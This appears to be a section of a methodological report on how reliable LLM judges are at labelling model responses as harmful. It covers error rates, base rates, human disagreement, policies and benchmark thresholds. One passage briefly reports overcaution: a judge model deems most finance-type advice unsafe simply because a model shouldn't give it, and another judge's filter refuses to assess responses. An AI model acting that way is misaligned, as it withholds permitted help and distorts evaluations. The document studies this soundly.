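Several other recent studies compare judges with human labels. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safety method for models that process audio, checked its judge against people who labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two authors labelled 240 responses, many of which they chose because automatic judges disagreed about them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses to prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* covers AI agents that carry out tasks with tools in nine languages.

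| Study | Human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 responses in their original style | Four judges missed 2% to 50% of harmful responses and flagged 10% to 22% of harmless ones |
| *SARSteer* | 500 responses | The judge missed 1.6% of harmful responses and flagged 13.7% of harmless ones |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 2,303 pairs | 11 judges agreed with people on 62% to 71% |
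| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | 132 clear cases out of 240 | Two of the judges agreed with people on 77% and 78% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642 responses | Four judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset |
| Vij and colleagues | Responses in ten languages | The judge disagreed with people on more than 5% in six languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese |
| UK AISI | Agent runs in nine languages | Two judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28%, mostly by being too lenient |

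These figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies chose their responses differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only responses that another judge had flagged, and 78% of those flags were false. The four judges therefore mostly assessed responses that a similar system had already misjudged. Their poor results show that a second judge may not catch the first one's false alarms, but they don't measure the judges' accuracy across all responses.

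A judge that does well on a balanced sample may be less reliable when harmful responses are rare. The judge in *SARSteer* matched human labels on 90.8% of responses, but 37% of that sample was harmful. If only 1% of responses were harmful, a judge with the same error rates would flag 14.5% of all responses, and 93% of those flags would be false.

False alarms also add up when evaluators sample many responses to each prompt and count the prompt as a failure if the judge flags any of them. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the method that seemed best at getting past safeguards fell to last place after correcting for false alarms. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

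### How wording and subject change the verdicts

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to the same 400 requests, using 12 versions of the judging instructions that all defined harm in the same way. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under nearly every version, but those in between often swapped. For example, GLM-5 had a higher harm rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

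Copyright requests swung by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. They make up a quarter of the test, so they probably account for most of the instability. Zhang had no human labels and can't say which version was most accurate.

The type of harm also mattered in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), which compared six judges on about 350 responses. The judges were more consistent about obvious harms such as violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. GPT-4o-mini gave all the advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, so it was perfectly consistent but didn't distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice.

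The direction of the errors can also vary. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect human rights, a judge called Fanar missed violations 14 to 20 times as often as it raised false alarms. Adding a few examples to its instructions cut the ratio to about five to one. Another judge raised false alarms more often than it missed violations. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from assessing many of the responses that violated human rights. Excluding these responses from the results would make the tested models look safer.

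### When people disagree about harm

So far, the human labels have counted as correct, but people often disagree about harm too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, the two raters classed 108 of the 240 responses as ambiguous or partly harmful. The sample favours difficult cases, so the share would be lower among ordinary responses.

The best-known collection of such disagreements is the *DICES Dataset* (2023), which contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. Its creators balanced the raters by demographic group, and *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) says the dataset treats differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias. The creators acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere disagreement from careless ratings or badly designed questions. The repeated ratings described in "Estimating the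 floor from repeated human labels" would help identify the careless ones.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines how to choose a judge when more than one rating is defensible. It considers using judges to block harmful outputs and to estimate how common they are. Both uses require turning a split opinion into a yes or a no, and the rule for doing so can change the result a great deal.

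Suppose that everyone considers 20 of 1,000 responses harmful, 30% of people consider another 100 harmful, and nobody objects to the rest. The correct harm rate then depends on what is being measured. It is 2% by majority vote, 5% as the average share of people who object to each response, and 12% as the share of responses that at least some people consider harmful.

The main reason to keep the disagreement is that a majority vote can hide harm to a minority. If the 30% of raters who object mostly belong to the group that the responses insult, they may understand the harm better than the other 70%. Averaging all the ratings would still understate how the responses affect that group, so an evaluator should also report each group's ratings separately.

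### Labelling against a fixed policy

The alternative is to give annotators written rules and ask whether each response breaks them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges the Judges?* for 37,660 responses in Chinese, using a policy with 269 specific risks. They labelled 7,079 responses unsafe and 465 disputed, and left the disputed ones out of the harm rate. The overall rate would have been 18.8% with all the disputed responses counted as safe and 20.0% with all of them counted as unsafe, so the disputes hardly affect it.

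That small number of disputes doesn't prove that the policy is clear. Three language models made the first judgements, and experts inspected only a fifth of the responses on which all three agreed. If the models agreed on a wrong or debatable label, the experts would probably have missed it. The detailed policy is also private, so outsiders can't check the labels against it.

With a policy, evaluators can say that a judge's label is wrong, not just that some people disagree with it. But the same response can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another. Yang and colleagues generally count a faithful translation of harmful text as unsafe, because it reproduces the harmful meaning. OpenAI's policies permit translating disallowed text. When GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 out of 1 on hateful content, OpenAI investigated and attributed the score to requests for such translations.

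This was a useful check, but as with answer keys, an evaluator who investigates only the disappointing results will mostly raise the model's score.

Policies also differ on how to label partial help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a response as harmful if it gives some of the requested information with many caveats, while *Beyond Attack Success Rate* classifies such responses as ambiguous. Labels can also depend on the law. One prompt in the ten-language test was meant to involve violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the annotators were working under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

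A fixed policy seems better for deciding whether a model meets a stated requirement, since developers need to know the rules in advance. Ratings from a varied group of people are more useful for deciding what to include in the policy and for finding harms its writers overlooked.

### Noise at a pass-or-fail threshold

Judge errors matter most when a decision depends on whether a model's harm rate is below a limit. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, gives its top grade, "Excellent", only to models with at most 0.1% violating responses. Even with a perfect judge, showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with no violations. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a completely harmless model would have a measured violation rate of about 1%, ten times the limit.

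An evaluator can adjust the limit to allow for the judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the formula

adjusted limit = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × original limit

For a limit of 0.2% and the judge from the first example, the adjusted limit is 1.178%. But this result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate is really 0.8%, a model with a harm rate of 0.42%, about twice the 0.2% limit, could pass. If it is 1.2%, a model that never does harm would fail. The evaluator therefore also needs a margin for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

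*AILuminate*'s other grades compare a model's measured rate with that of a reference system. MLCommons says these grades are much less sensitive to the judge's bias because it affects both rates. The comparison helps, but false alarms still pull the ratio of the two rates towards 1. Suppose the reference system has a true harm rate of 2%, and the judge again has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

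| True harm rate | True ratio | Correct grade | Measured ratio | Grade given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | Very Good | 0.68 | Good |
| 2% | 1 | Good | 1 | Good |
| 6% | 3 | Poor | 2.28 | Fair |

The judge's errors make the safer model look less safe than it is and the more dangerous one look safer. *AILuminate* reports that judge error was the largest source of uncertainty it observed and that a model's error band can cover several grades. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the judge in an earlier version of the benchmark was right on only 70.4% of 1,320 human-labelled responses.

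### False alarms and missed harms

MLCommons deliberately accepts many false alarms so that its judge misses as few violations as possible. Whether that is the right choice depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. The table compares two invented judges on 100,000 responses, 200 of which are harmful.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Harms missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
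| Strict | 90% | 1% | 20 | 998 |
| Lenient | 60% | 0.1% | 80 | 100 |

The strict judge catches 60 more harmful responses but raises about 900 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing one harmful response is worse than raising 15 false alarms. That is clearly true if the response could help someone build a weapon and a false alarm only takes up a minute of a reviewer's time. It may not be true for mild insults, especially if each false alarm blocks a useful answer.

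The lenient judge is better for measuring progress. If the developer halves the true harm rate, the share of responses that the lenient judge flags falls by 27%, compared with 8% for the strict judge. A developer may therefore need one judge to block harmful responses and another to measure how common they are, although the second could be the same judge with a higher threshold for flagging.
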